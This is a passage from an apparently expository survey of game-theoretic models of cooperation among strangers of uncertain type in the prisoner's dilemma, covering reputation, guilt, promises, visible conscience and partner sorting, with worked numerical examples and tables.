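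The remaining partners' reputation rises in the table because other partners have defected and lost theirs. No one has become more cooperative, and the 20 conditional cooperators are the same people throughout. A strategic partner who reaches round three without defecting has gained a reputation by cooperating in the earlier rounds, when 90 other strategic partners defected.

Some cooperation is possible in four rounds with an even lower prior if the strategic players who defect before the last round all start in the same round. For example, if 10 of 90 partners are conditional cooperators, π is 1/9. In round one, 60 of the 80 strategic partners defect. The other 20 cooperate in rounds one to three, along with the conditional cooperators, and defect in round four. Cooperating and defecting in round one are each worth 0.5 to a strategic player. However, only a third of partners cooperate in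 round one, compared with 80% in the table.

In longer games, strategic players can cooperate in the early rounds and gradually stop, even when there is little initial doubt that their partners are strategic. Working the equations back to ten rounds gives a required prior of about 0.011, or 1.1%. Each additional round lowers the required prior by roughly a third, because on average about a third of partners stop cooperating per round, which raises the reputation of the rest by half. The general theorem implies nothing about a game as short as ten rounds.

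It can also have strategic players who never cooperate. Cooper and colleagues calculate when that is an equilibrium too. If all other strategic players defect from the start, a strategic player who cooperates risks ℓ in round one for a chance of finding a conditional cooperator, with whom she can then cooperate until the last round. In a game of T rounds, this is not worth trying if

π ≤ ℓ/(ℓ + T − 1).

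With ℓ = 1, that means one quarter for four rounds and one tenth for ten. Uniform defection by strategic players is therefore an equilibrium in each of the three- and four-round examples above. At a prior of 0.1, it stops being an equilibrium once the game has more than ten rounds, because searching for a conditional cooperator is then worthwhile even for a player who expects no other strategic player to cooperate. Some cooperation by selfish players is thus unavoidable in long games, while in short games whether they cooperate depends on what they expect of each other.

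The stakes matter as well as the number of rounds. In the two-round game, doubling all payoffs in round two halves the prior needed for everyone to cooperate in round one, from 1/3 to 1/6. Andreoni and Samuelson study this effect among players with varying private tastes for cooperation, holding the total stakes fixed. As more of the total moves into round two, more players cooperate in round one to encourage their partner to cooperate later. But larger later stakes also give players more reason to feign goodwill, so mutual cooperation in round one predicts cooperation in round two less reliably. Andreoni and Samuelson find that players earn the most when the stakes in round two are one and a half to two times those in round one.

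Laboratory results are divided. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the reputation model predicted behaviour well. But Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed players their partners' past record, so that nobody could build a reputation, and found that cooperation increased.

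### Selfish players who pose as fair-minded

The conditional cooperators in these short games follow their rule to the last round without weighing the risk. In *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences*, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013) consider players who do weigh it and who may dislike unequal outcomes. A player who dislikes them loses α (envy) for each unit her partner earns more than she does, and β (guilt) for each unit she earns more than her partner.

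When one player exploits the other, their payoffs differ by b + ℓ. Exploiting a cooperator is thus worth b − β(b + ℓ), and a player prefers mutual cooperation if

β ≥ (b − 1)/(b + ℓ).

With b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, this threshold is 0.2. We can call a player whose guilt is at least this strong fair-minded. She cooperates if she is confident enough that her partner will. Being exploited hurts her more than it hurts a strategic player, because envy raises her loss from ℓ to ℓ + α(b + ℓ).

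Duffy and Muñoz-García model a two-round game between a fair-minded player, whose preferences both players know, and a partner who is either fair-minded or relatively free of guilt. Only the partner knows his own type. In their equilibrium, both players cooperate in round one whichever type the partner is. In round two, the fair-minded player cooperates again, and so does a fair-minded partner, but a partner relatively free of guilt defects, which Duffy and Muñoz-García call backstabbing. A partner with no guilt earns 1 in round one and 1.5 in round two, for a total of 2.5. If he had defected in round one, she would have defected in round two, and his total would have been 1.5.

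She must be willing to cooperate in round two even though round one has told her nothing. Let π be her prior that the partner is fair-minded. She cooperates if

π ≥ [ℓ + α(b + ℓ)] / [1 − b + ℓ + (α + β)(b + ℓ)].

With α = β = 0.4, a fair-minded player gets 0.5 from exploiting a cooperator and −2 from being exploited, so she needs a prior of at least 0.8, compared with only one third in the two-round game with grim players. Her threshold is higher because she cooperates in the last round only if she thinks her partner is likely enough to do the same, while a grim player cooperates whatever the odds. If her prior is too low, both players defect in round one.

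Duffy and Muñoz-García also ask whether a fair-minded partner could prove himself in round one by doing something a selfish one would not. He would have to cooperate while the other player defected, and accept that loss to get mutual cooperation in round two. But a selfish partner has more to gain from the same sacrifice, because he can exploit her in round two instead of cooperating. They assume, following experimental evidence from the Netherlands, that people who feel less guilt also feel less envy, so the sacrifice hurts the selfish partner less too. Whenever it is worth making for the fair-minded partner, it is also worth making for the selfish one, so it cannot show her which type he is.

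Doubt about one player's type is enough to sustain cooperation here, unlike in Kreps and colleagues' second model, because the other player is known to be fair-minded. She may therefore cooperate in the last round, so her partner has something to gain by deceiving her.

She may even benefit from the deception. If she had known that her partner was selfish, both would have defected throughout and earned 0. As it is, she earns 1 in round one before she loses ℓ + α(b + ℓ) in round two, so she comes out ahead if

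α < (1 − ℓ)/(b + ℓ).

With ℓ = 1 this is impossible. With b = 1.3, ℓ = 0.2 and α = 0.4, she earns 1 and then loses 0.8, so trusting a partner who betrayed her leaves her 0.2 better off. The selfish partner gains in either case.

The order of moves changes how much trust she needs. If she moves first in each round, defecting earns her nothing, because either kind of partner answers it with defection. She then cooperates in the last round if her prior is at least

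[ℓ + α(b + ℓ)] / [1 + ℓ + α(b + ℓ)],

which is two thirds with b = 1.5, ℓ = 1 and α = 0.4, compared with 0.8 when both move at once. If she moves second, she sees what her partner has done before she chooses, so he has no chance to stab her in the back. Even a selfish partner then cooperates in both rounds, whatever her prior, since she returns whichever move he makes.

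## The view that players are reluctant to exploit an honest partner

A player who cooperates to protect her reputation needs later rounds to benefit from it. Lukyanov and Li explain cooperation between strangers who play only one round. Their strategic player has a moral aversion to exploiting someone who would never have exploited her. If she defects on an honest partner, this aversion lowers her payoff by m, from b to b − m. Her payoff is not reduced if she defects on another strategic player, even one who cooperated.

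Since m is greater than b − 1, she would cooperate with a partner she knew was honest, but she would defect against one she knew was strategic. Usually she doesn't know which type her partner is, so she must weigh the risk of wronging an honest partner against the gain from defecting against a strategic one.

### The cutoff rule

The players are also unsure of each other's exploitation loss, ℓ. Each player's ℓ is drawn at random from a distribution that both know, but only that player learns its value. Everyone has the same b and m. Each player then makes a definite choice that the partner can't predict, so nobody has to choose at random.

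Let p be the probability that a strategic partner cooperates. Compared with cooperating, defecting costs a player m − b + 1 if her partner is honest. It gains her b − 1 if he is strategic and cooperates, and ℓ if he is strategic and defects. She does at least as well by cooperating if

π(m − b + 1) ≥ (1 − π)[p(b − 1) + (1 − p)ℓ].

Only the right side depends on ℓ, and it rises with ℓ. She therefore cooperates if her loss is no higher than a cutoff:

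ℓ* = [π(m − b + 1)/(1 − π) − p(b − 1)] / (1 − p).

Suppose b = 1.5, m = 2, π = 0.2, and half of strategic partners cooperate. Defecting on an honest partner leaves the player 1.5 worse off, which is an average loss of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 across all partners. Defecting on strategic partners adds an average gain of 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.5ℓ). She cooperates if ℓ is at most 0.25, because the gain is then no larger than the loss.

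The probability p depends in turn on the cutoff that strategic players use. In a symmetric equilibrium, both players use the same cutoff, and p is the chance that a player's loss falls below it. If losses in this example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium cutoff is about 0.32, so about 32% of strategic players cooperate. Without the moral cost, no strategic player would cooperate, however common honest players were.

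### When a partner's willingness to cooperate is discouraging

Suppose that every strategic partner cooperates. Defecting then gains b − 1 against each of them and costs m − b + 1 against an honest partner, so a player cooperates if

π ≥ (b − 1)/m.

This critical belief is 0.25 in the example. Below it, a player becomes less willing to cooperate as her partner becomes more willing. At π = 0.2, her cutoff is 0.375 if no strategic partner cooperates, 0.25 if half do and zero if three quarters do. Above the critical belief, the effect reverses. At π = 0.4, her cutoff is 1 if no strategic partner cooperates and 1.5 if half do.

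A player whose loss, ℓ, is exactly at the cutoff shows why, since she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If her ℓ is 0.25, she gains 0.5 by defecting on a strategic partner who cooperates and only 0.25 by defecting on one who defects, so news that more partners will cooperate makes defecting more attractive to her. If her ℓ is 1, she gains 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the same news makes her cooperate. Below the critical belief, the indifferent player's loss is always smaller than b − 1, and economists call the players' choices strategic substitutes. Above it, her loss is larger than b − 1, and the choices are strategic complements.

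When choices are complements, expectations can be self-fulfilling. With b still 1.5, m still 2 and losses still spread evenly between 0 and 1, suppose 9 of 34 possible partners are honest, so that π is about 0.26. If players expect all strategic partners to cooperate, cooperating is best for everyone. But if they expect 60% to cooperate, the cutoff is 0.6, and exactly 60% do. An expectation of 90% is also self-fulfilling, but unstable. If players expected slightly more than 90%, the share cooperating would exceed their expectation and climb to 100%, while a slightly lower expectation would make it fall to 60%.

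These three equilibria exist together only for beliefs between 0.25 and about 0.27. Above that range, there is only one symmetric equilibrium, and every strategic player cooperates in it. Lukyanov and Li show that there is always such a range just above (b − 1)/m if some players' losses exceed b − 1 and the distribution of losses meets a standard regularity condition. In their own example, b is 3, m is 50 and losses run evenly from 0 to 8, which gives three equilibria for beliefs between 0.04 and about 0.061. If no loss exceeds b − 1, there is one symmetric equilibrium at every belief.

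### Common and hidden beliefs

A player may not know how trusting a stranger is. When beliefs are common, both players hold the same belief π and know that they do. When beliefs are hidden, each player knows only her own belief and treats her partner's as an independent draw from a known distribution.

Lukyanov and Li compare the two cases with losses and beliefs both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table uses b = 3 and m = 50. Setting b = 3 violates the condition b − ℓ < 2, but that condition matters only in a repeated game. When beliefs are common, a b of at least 2 guarantees a single symmetric equilibrium.

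| Belief that the partner is honest | Strategic players who cooperate, common beliefs | Strategic players who cooperate, hidden beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 63% | 0% |
| 0.038 | 91% | 0% |
| 0.039 | 95% | 66% |
| 0.0395 | 97% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 100% |

With hidden beliefs, nobody cooperates at beliefs below about 0.0385, and everybody does above about 0.0393. With common beliefs, cooperation rises gradually until everybody cooperates at the critical belief, 2/50 = 0.04.

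A strategic player whose belief is 0.02 and whose loss is 0.3 would reduce her payoff by 48 if she defected on an honest partner, or by 0.96 on average. If beliefs are hidden, she expects a strategic partner to cooperate about 96% of the time, because few of the beliefs he might hold are low enough to make him defect. Defecting against such partners gains her about 1.9 on average, so she defects. If she knows that he shares her low opinion, she expects him to cooperate only 37% of the time. Defecting then gains her about 0.92, which is less than 0.96, so she cooperates.

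When a player's belief is 0.0395, a partner known to share it cooperates 97% of the time. If his belief is hidden, she expects him to cooperate 96% of the time. Exploiting him is then slightly less tempting, and the few players with the highest losses cooperate too.

In this example, the reversal occurs where a partner known to share a strategic player's belief would cooperate more often than a partner whose belief she doesn't know. Lukyanov and Li explain the reversal differently, saying that at higher beliefs the game starts to resemble a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the other does. That can't be the reason here, because every loss is below b − 1 = 2, so a partner's cooperation always makes a strategic player more inclined to defect.

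The benefit from hidden beliefs is tiny here. It exists only for beliefs between about 0.0392 and 0.04, and is always less than four percentage points. An observer who doesn't know the players' beliefs would expect 97.6% of strategic players to cooperate if beliefs are common and 96.1% if they are hidden. Both figures are high because about 96% of the possible beliefs are above the critical belief.

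In this before-the-fact comparison, too, strategic players can cooperate more often when beliefs are hidden than when they are common, but only if the moral cost, m, is modest. With b = 3, m must lie between 2 and about 2.25. At m = 2.1, 13.8% of strategic players cooperate if beliefs are hidden and 12.5% if they are common.

These results depend heavily on how trusting the typical player is. Suppose b is 3 and m is 50 as before, but beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.04. A player who doesn't know her partner's belief now expects him to cooperate only 42% of the time if he is strategic. Hiding beliefs then increases cooperation for all beliefs between about 0.022 and 0.04. At 0.03, every strategic player cooperates if beliefs are hidden, compared with 63% if they are common knowledge. Averaged over all beliefs, the rates are close, at 42% and 41%. Hiding beliefs discourages players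 who are less trusting than most and encourages those who are more trusting, so the range in the first example is narrow because that example assumes a very trusting population.

Lukyanov and Li also state that there is always only one symmetric equilibrium when beliefs are hidden. This is true of the examples above but not in general. If b = 1.5, m = 2 and losses lie between 0 and 1, as before, and all beliefs lie between 0.26 and 0.27, universal cooperation is an equilibrium because every belief exceeds 0.25, but cooperation by about 60% of strategic players is also an equilibrium. Hiding the beliefs changes little here because they are so similar.

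### Unequal beliefs and larger groups

Two players may also hold different beliefs and know that they do. Lukyanov and Li give the example of a soldier and a civilian, with the soldier more suspicious. If the pessimist's belief is below (b − 1)/m and the optimist's is above it, a further rise in the optimist's trust makes the pessimist cooperate less.

With b = 1.5, m = 2 and losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, let the pessimist's belief be 0.2 and the optimist's 0.25. If both are strategic, the optimist cooperates half the time and the pessimist a quarter of the time. If the optimist's belief rises to 0.3, he cooperates 66% of the time and the pessimist 13%. If it rises to one third, he cooperates 75% of the time and she never does. She cooperates less, even though her belief about whether he is honest is unchanged, because she has learned that he is more likely to cooperate if he is strategic,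 and she has no scruples about exploiting him in that case.

Lukyanov and Li extend the idea to groups, where defecting resembles breaking a taboo. A defector suffers the moral cost only if everyone else in the group is honest, which has probability πⁿ when there are n others. Even if all the others cooperate, a strategic player does so only if πⁿ is at least (b − 1)/m. With b = 3 and m = 50, π must be at least 0.04 when there is one other person, 0.2 when there are two and about 0.72 when there are ten. If she instead felt the full cost whenever at least one of the others was honest, a π of about 0.004 would be enough with ten others. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as groups grow under the first assumption and easier under the second. Which assumption is closer to people's real scruples is an empirical question.

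### Whether the moral cost assumes the conclusion

Against an honest partner, a strategic player in this model gets 1 by cooperating and b − m, which is less than 1, by defecting, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the partner matters only because it makes her unsure whether she is in the dilemma or in a game where cooperating is better. Cooperating is better against an honest partner because of the moral cost, m, and the larger m is, the less trust she needs. With b = 3, the critical belief is 0.04 if m is 50, 0.5 if m is 4 and 0.8 if m is 2.5. An m of 50 means that she minds exploiting an honest partner fifty times as much as she values moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

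The model also needs the cost to depend on what the partner is rather than on what he does. Suppose instead that she suffered m whenever she defected on a partner who cooperated, whatever his type. If q is the overall probability that he cooperates, she would then cooperate when

q(m − b + 1) ≥ (1 − q)ℓ.

A higher q always makes this condition easier to satisfy, so a partner's willingness to cooperate would never discourage her, and one player's optimism could not make the other defect more. Two of the model's most distinctive results therefore depend on her feeling no guilt towards a strategic player who cooperated with her.

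Lukyanov and Li suggest guilt as one source of this reluctance, and experiments support the idea that people feel such guilt. Miettinen and Suetens (2008), in *Communication and Guilt in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured guilt after a game in which players could talk beforehand. Players felt guilty only if they had defected while the other cooperated, and felt guiltier if the two had agreed to cooperate. This is good evidence that people feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator, but it doesn't show that they feel guilty only toward partners who would have cooperated no matter what.

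Guilt may instead depend on what the partner expects. Charness and Dufwenberg (2004), in *Promises & Partnership*, found support for the theory that people try to meet others' expectations to avoid guilt. If so, players would feel little guilt about defecting on an honest partner who expected to be exploited, but could feel a lot about defecting on a strategic partner who expected cooperation.

### Promises and ostracism

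Broken promises could be a closer match. Lukyanov and Li suggest a case in which the players exchange promises before they choose, and neither is sure whether the other regards the agreement as binding. An honest partner is then one who regards it as binding and might sue a player for breaking it.

Bahel, Ball and Sarangi (2022) model such promises in *Communication and cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma games*. Players can first send a message offering to cooperate if the other does, and they suffer a private cost if they deceive someone after sending it. This cost comes from a player's own words and varies between players, whereas in Lukyanov and Li's model the moral cost is the same for everyone and comes from the type of the person wronged. When lying is costly enough, talk can change the outcome, because defection may no longer be dominant for a player who has promised to cooperate. With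 b = 1.5, anyone whose cost of lying exceeds 0.5 would rather keep her word to a partner who keeps his.

Bahel and colleagues study the equilibrium with the most cooperation, and find that people cooperate less often as the gain from lying or the loss from being deceived increases. They also find that cooperation may fall when a population starts to value honesty more. In Lukyanov and Li's model, greater trust can also reduce cooperation, because a more trusting partner can be a more tempting target.

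A high-stakes television game show offers evidence on whether people keep promises when they would gain by breaking them. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, analysed the show as a prisoner's dilemma and found that 40% of players volunteered a promise to cooperate. These players were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than the others. But people who already intended to cooperate may have been readier to promise, so the difference need not measure the effect of promising.

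Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, tried to separate the act of promising from its effect on the listener. In their trust game, one player could write a message to another, who then decided whether to trust her. Half the time, the experimenters replaced the message with a blank sheet. Writers who had made a promise were more trustworthy than the others even when nobody received it. Ismayilov and Potters conclude that a promise commits the person who makes it, though here too people chose whether to promise. Writers were also more trustworthy when their message arrived, whether or not it contained a promise, so something besides keeping promises must also have influenced them.

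Other experiments show that talking does not reliably help. In *When words fail*, Spencer and Russell (2025) found more cooperation when players could not communicate about their intentions. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers made public statements before an indefinitely repeated game. Some forms of communication reduced cooperation, which fell even when players could publicly commit to an action. The repeated game has many equilibria and gives players other reasons to cooperate, so this result is weak evidence about moral reluctance to exploit a partner in a single encounter. It is still some evidence that promises do not dependably create that reluctance.

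Players could also be reluctant because they would lose material payoffs later. Lukyanov and Li sketch a longer game in which players keep meeting new partners and stay in the game with probability δ after each round. Anyone who has defected on an honest partner gets nothing from then on, because nobody will deal with her. If V is what a player with a clean record can expect from future rounds, defecting on an honest partner gains her b − 1 now and loses her δV, which takes the place of the moral cost. If a clean record is worth 1 a round, she refrains when δ is greater than (b − 1)/b, the same threshold as in the open-ended game between two selfish players.

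This reply requires giving up the setting that made the model interesting, a single encounter. It also fits awkwardly with the idea of an honest player, who cooperates with everyone, including known offenders. An offender's payoff can fall to zero only if honest people can avoid her. Others must also be able to tell that her victim was honest, since defecting on a strategic player leaves her record clean. Li and Lukyanov's later model with public records develops the idea.

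### Reciprocity when motives are unknown

A player may be reluctant to exploit a kind partner even if she doesn't care what type he is. In *Reciprocity with Uncertainty About Others*, Sohn and Wu (2021) study players who want to reciprocate both kindness and unkindness. They measure a player's kindness as her partner's expected payoff minus the midpoint between the most and the least she could reasonably have given him. Her extra payoff is the product of her kindness, her partner's kindness, and θ, her privately known sensitivity to reciprocity.

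In one example b is 2 and ℓ is 1. Cooperating costs a player 1 whatever her partner does, and raises his payoff by 2 whatever he does. Her kindness is therefore 1 if she cooperates and −1 if she defects. If he cooperates with probability p, his kindness is 2p − 1. Cooperating instead of defecting adds 2θ(2p − 1) to her reciprocity payoff, so she cooperates if

θ ≥ 1/[2(2p − 1)],

provided p is above one half. If it isn't, she doesn't regard him as kind and defects.

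Sohn and Wu let sensitivities range evenly from 0.45 to 0.95. If the players know each other's sensitivity, they can both cooperate whenever both are at 0.5 or above. Since 90% of players meet that threshold, 81% of pairs can cooperate. If sensitivities are private, nobody cooperates. A player knows that at least 10% of partners will defect, so p is at most 0.9, and she needs a sensitivity of at least 0.625 to cooperate. Only 65% of players have that much, so p is at most 0.65, and she would then need a sensitivity of about 1.67, which nobody has.

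By contrast, doubt about whether the partner is honest can lead Lukyanov and Li's players to cooperate, since two players who knew each other to be strategic would defect. Doubt affects Sohn and Wu's players differently because, without it, they may learn that their partner is a reciprocator like themselves, which reassures them.

Sohn and Wu prove that knowing each other's sensitivity never reduces mutual cooperation if, in the notation used here, b − 1 is no greater than ℓ. They compare the most cooperative equilibrium in each case, because universal defection is always an equilibrium too. When b − 1 is much larger than ℓ, uncertainty can increase mutual cooperation. In an example with b = 2 and ℓ of about 0.02, the rate is about 67% among players who don't know each other's sensitivity, compared with 64% among players who do. Cooperating raises a defector's payoff by 2 but a cooperator's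 by only 1.02. A player who cooperates without knowing whether her partner will do the same is therefore being more generous than one who knows he will, and she values her own generosity as long as she thinks he is probably kind.

Doubt about a partner's type helps cooperation more when one player moves first. Suppose b = 2 and ℓ = 1. If the second mover knows that her partner was sure she was a reciprocator, she needs a sensitivity of at least 1 to return his cooperation. If she knows he thought the probability was only 0.6, she needs about 0.71, because she is more grateful that he took a risk in trusting her. Sohn and Wu find that if second movers are more likely to be reciprocators than selfish, strangers reach mutual cooperation at least as often as players who know each other's motives.

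### A proposed experiment

Lukyanov and Li outline a laboratory test of their model. Participants would play a prisoner's dilemma knowing that their partner might be a computer program that always cooperates, and that they would lose m if they defected on it. To make beliefs common, the experimenter would announce the probability of meeting the program. To keep beliefs hidden, the experimenter would say only that there was some chance of meeting it, and would later ask those who cooperated what they had thought the probability was. Lukyanov and Li predict that announcing the probability will increase cooperation when the probability is low and reduce it when the probability is high.

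The second half of that prediction would be very hard to test with values like b = 3 and m = 50 if participants' beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Announcing the probability would reduce cooperation by less than four percentage points, and only if the probability were between 0.0392 and 0.04. The experimenter would need participants with a much narrower range of beliefs, and would have to ask both cooperators and defectors what they believed.

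A monetary penalty would also not show whether people have the scruples that the model attributes to them. It would test how they respond to a penalty imposed by the experimenter. It might even weaken those scruples, since Miettinen and Suetens found that players felt less guilty about defecting on a cooperator when they were fined for it. In June 2026, the economics index IDEAS listed only one work citing Lukyanov and Li's paper, which was their own later model, and no study that had carried out the experiment.

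## The view that honest players must be recognised or sorted

Honest players do badly when they meet partners at random. In the earlier ten-round example, where 90% of partners were honest, honest players averaged 8 and strategic players 13.5. If the honest players could have recognised and chosen one another, each would have earned 10, and the strategic players, left with each other, would have earned nothing. Writers who take this view treat uncertainty about types as an obstacle that cooperative people have to overcome, for example by reading a stranger's face or by risking a little on a new partner and seeing what happens.

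### A conscience that others can see

The economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience can benefit its owner if other people can see it. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he gives blushing as an example. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as a blusher helps when people are looking for someone to trust.

Koliofotis (2021) notes in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* that Frank calls people honest if they don't cheat a partner in a joint venture even when nobody can punish them. Frank's dishonest people always cheat. Unlike an honest player in the sense used here, his honest people can refuse to deal with someone and work alone, which earns them 0, the same as mutual defection.

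Anyone can claim to have a conscience, so Frank relies on signs that are hard to fake, such as posture, sweating and facial expression. If dishonest people could copy these signs effortlessly, the signs would be as useless as the claim.

If people can tell the types apart at a glance, honest people deal only with each other and earn 1, while dishonest people earn 0. Frank assumes that higher-earning types become more common, so the dishonest eventually die out. If nobody can tell the types apart, dishonest people earn πb on average and honest people who join ventures earn π − (1 − π)ℓ, which is always less. Honesty then dies out, or survives only among people who work alone.

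Frank's more realistic case lets honest people find each other, but at a cost. Let c be what it costs an honest person to check a partner's character. If she checks, she ends up with an honest partner and earns 1 − c. If she trusts whoever comes along, she earns π − (1 − π)ℓ. Checking is better when

π < 1 − c/(1 + ℓ).

With ℓ = 1 and c = 0.5, an honest person should check if fewer than 75% of people are honest. Below that level, honest people check and earn 0.5, while dishonest people can pair only with each other and earn 0, so honesty spreads. Above it, honest people stop checking. If 80% of people are honest and b = 1.5, honest people then earn 0.6 and dishonest people earn 1.2, so dishonesty spreads. The population settles at 75% honest, and the other 25% survive because checking isn't worthwhile when most people are honest.

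If checking cost only 0.2, the population would settle at 90% honest. Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* accordingly links a higher cost of detecting character to a larger share of defectors. If checking cost more than 1, it would never be worthwhile, because an honest person would do better working alone.

### Unreliable signs and mimics

Frank also considers signs that anyone can see but that sometimes mislead. Suppose 80% of honest people look trustworthy, but so do 30% of dishonest people. If half the population is honest, then out of every 100 people, 40 are honest and look trustworthy, and 15 are dishonest and look trustworthy. A trustworthy-looking stranger is therefore honest with probability 40/55, or about 73%. An honest person gains by joining a venture if this probability is at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ), the threshold for a first mover facing conditional cooperators. With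 ℓ = 1, the threshold is one half, so she joins.

If only 20% of people are honest, the same signs give a 40% probability that her partner is honest, and she works alone. Honest people then earn no more than dishonest ones, so they have no advantage that could make them more common. Frank's own model avoids this problem because its most trustworthy-looking people are all honest, so some honest people can identify each other with certainty, however rare they are. He concludes that the two types will coexist, but a dishonest society could last indefinitely if dishonest people sometimes showed even the most convincing signs.

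Joseph Harrington (1989) published a comment on Frank's article under the same title, and Frank (1989) published a reply. Critics have since objected that the model has no mimics, people who look honest but cheat. Koliofotis agrees that Frank assumes there are none, and that mimics would drive out honest people if they could arise. But he thinks the fuller account in Frank's 1988 book answers the objection. If one emotion, such as sympathy, produces both the honest conduct and the visible sign, a mutation that removes the conduct will remove the sign too.

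This defence works only if the sign and the conduct share a cause. Koliofotis himself leaves open which emotions have distinct outward signs that people can recognise. Frank argues that people scrutinise each other more when cheats do more damage, but *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* pairs this with a parallel argument that people should become better at manipulation when cheating brings larger gains.

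### How often cooperators must recognise each other

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compares two dispositions. Straightforward maximisers always do what is best for themselves, so they defect. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they take to be like themselves and defect on everyone else. When they cooperate, they pass up the gain from defecting on a partner who is about to cooperate.

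Let π be the share of constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability r and cooperate. Otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability e, and he exploits her. Her average payoff is πr − (1 − π)eℓ, and a straightforward maximiser's is πeb. She does better if

r/e > b + ℓ(1 − π)/π.

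With b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, recognition must be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than 5.5 times as likely if only a fifth are. The required ratio falls as constrained maximisers become more common, but never below b.

Constrained maximisers can therefore be good at recognising each other and still earn less than straightforward maximisers. If r is 0.6, e is 0.3 and half the population is constrained, they recognise each other twice as often as they are exploited, but they earn 0.15 on average, against 0.225 for straightforward maximisers.

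Experiments suggest that people can recognise cooperators to some extent. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) describes experiments by Frank in which subjects spent 30 minutes together before playing. The subjects predicted their partners' choices quite accurately, and about 84% of them chose the move they expected from their partner. With only ten minutes together, subjects predicted less accurately and cooperated less.

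Bachi and colleagues also describe a television game in which pairs talked for several minutes before deciding whether to share their winnings. Players cooperated 42% of the time, and both players cooperated in 21% of pairs. Cooperators were thus more likely than defectors to have a partner who cooperated (50% against about 36%), but half of cooperators' partners still defected.

Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, also compared the earnings of selfish players and conditional cooperators. They too found that people predict their partners' behaviour better than chance, but the selfish players still earned more. They conclude that the evidence does not support the idea that cooperative people prosper by recognising each other. Gauthier's condition implies this result when recognition is better than chance but not accurate enough.

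### What talk can reveal

Gauthier's critics also object that once a constrained maximiser has recognised a partner who will cooperate, she would earn more by defecting. Her cooperation makes sense only if she can't drop her disposition at the last moment. Bachi and colleagues note that the game theorist Ken Binmore criticised Gauthier's theory for lacking microeconomic foundations, and they offer a formal model in which players are committed to their dispositions.

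In their model, each player privately chooses a rule of conduct and then talks to the other. During the conversation, each has a probability d of discovering the other's rule. Otherwise they learn nothing, and they never learn anything false. Each then acts as their rule requires. One possible rule is to defect against anyone found to be following a different rule, and to cooperate otherwise.

If both players follow this rule, both cooperate and earn 1. A player who instead plans to defect gets away with it with probability 1 − d, and so earns b(1 − d) on average. Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

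d ≥ (b − 1)/b,

which is one third when b = 1.5. The same formula gave the continuation probability needed in an open-ended game. There, a defector risked losing future cooperation, whereas here she risks losing it in the present round.

Some cooperation is possible even when players' rules are harder to detect. Bachi and colleagues work through a game with payoffs equivalent to b = 1.5 and ℓ = 0.5. If d is 0.2, the players can each cooperate up to 60% of the time, by always cooperating when they recognise each other's rule and sometimes cooperating when they learn nothing. Both then cooperate in 36% of games. If they cooperated more often when they learned nothing, a player would do better by defecting.

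The model requires players to fix their rules before they talk, because a strategic player who could change her mind afterwards would defect regardless of what she had discovered. The model also requires that talking involuntarily reveal the truth, which ordinary messages do not do.

Even without such leaks, words can reveal a player's type if people dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a speaker's payoff falls when he misstates his type. This turns his words from cheap talk into a costly signal, because some claims reduce one type's payoff more than another's. People do seem to dislike lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* combines data from 90 experimental studies and finds that people lie surprisingly little, mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

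A simple promise to cooperate may reveal little about who will keep it. Suppose that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and that a player who defects on a cooperator gets b. Suppose also that a partner cooperates with anyone who promises to cooperate, and defects on anyone who stays silent. If breaking a promise lowers a player's payoff by k, she will break it when b − k is greater than 1. She will still make the promise, because she would get only 0 by staying silent. Players who intend to cheat therefore make the same promise as those who don't, although the promise can still bind people who dislike lying enough, as in Bahel and colleagues' model.

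Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, reach a related result for markets in which buyers can't judge quality. The existence of honest people makes trade more likely only if a further condition, which they call traceability, prevents arbitrage.

Bachi and colleagues cite David Sally's review of 37 experiments from 1958 to 1992, in which communication raised cooperation by roughly 40%. That figure alone doesn't show why. Players may have identified each other's types, or talking may have made them more willing to cooperate.

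### Partners worth keeping

A player can also learn about a partner by playing with him, but if players can leave, someone who cheats one partner can move on to another who knows nothing about it. Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray study this problem in *Cooperation in Community Interaction without Information Flows* (1996). In their model, two partners stay together after each round if both want to. New partners have no information about each other's past, unlike those in *Observations on Cooperation*. Some players are patient, and others care only about the present round and always defect.

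A simplified version with two moves brings out the main idea. Let π be the share of patient people among those looking for a partner, and let each round count for δ = 0.9 times as much as the one before. Pairs stay together only if both cooperate. A patient partner who has passed this test is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10. If V is the expected payoff of a patient player who is about to meet a stranger and cooperate, then

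V = 10π + (1 − π)(−ℓ + δV).

If she defects on this stranger instead and cooperates with the next one, she gets πb + δV. The table compares the two plans for b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1.

| Patient people among those looking for a partner | Cooperate with the stranger | Defect, then find another partner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 6.22 | 6.04 |
| 50% | 8.18 | 8.11 |
| 70% | 9.18 | 9.31 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.50 |

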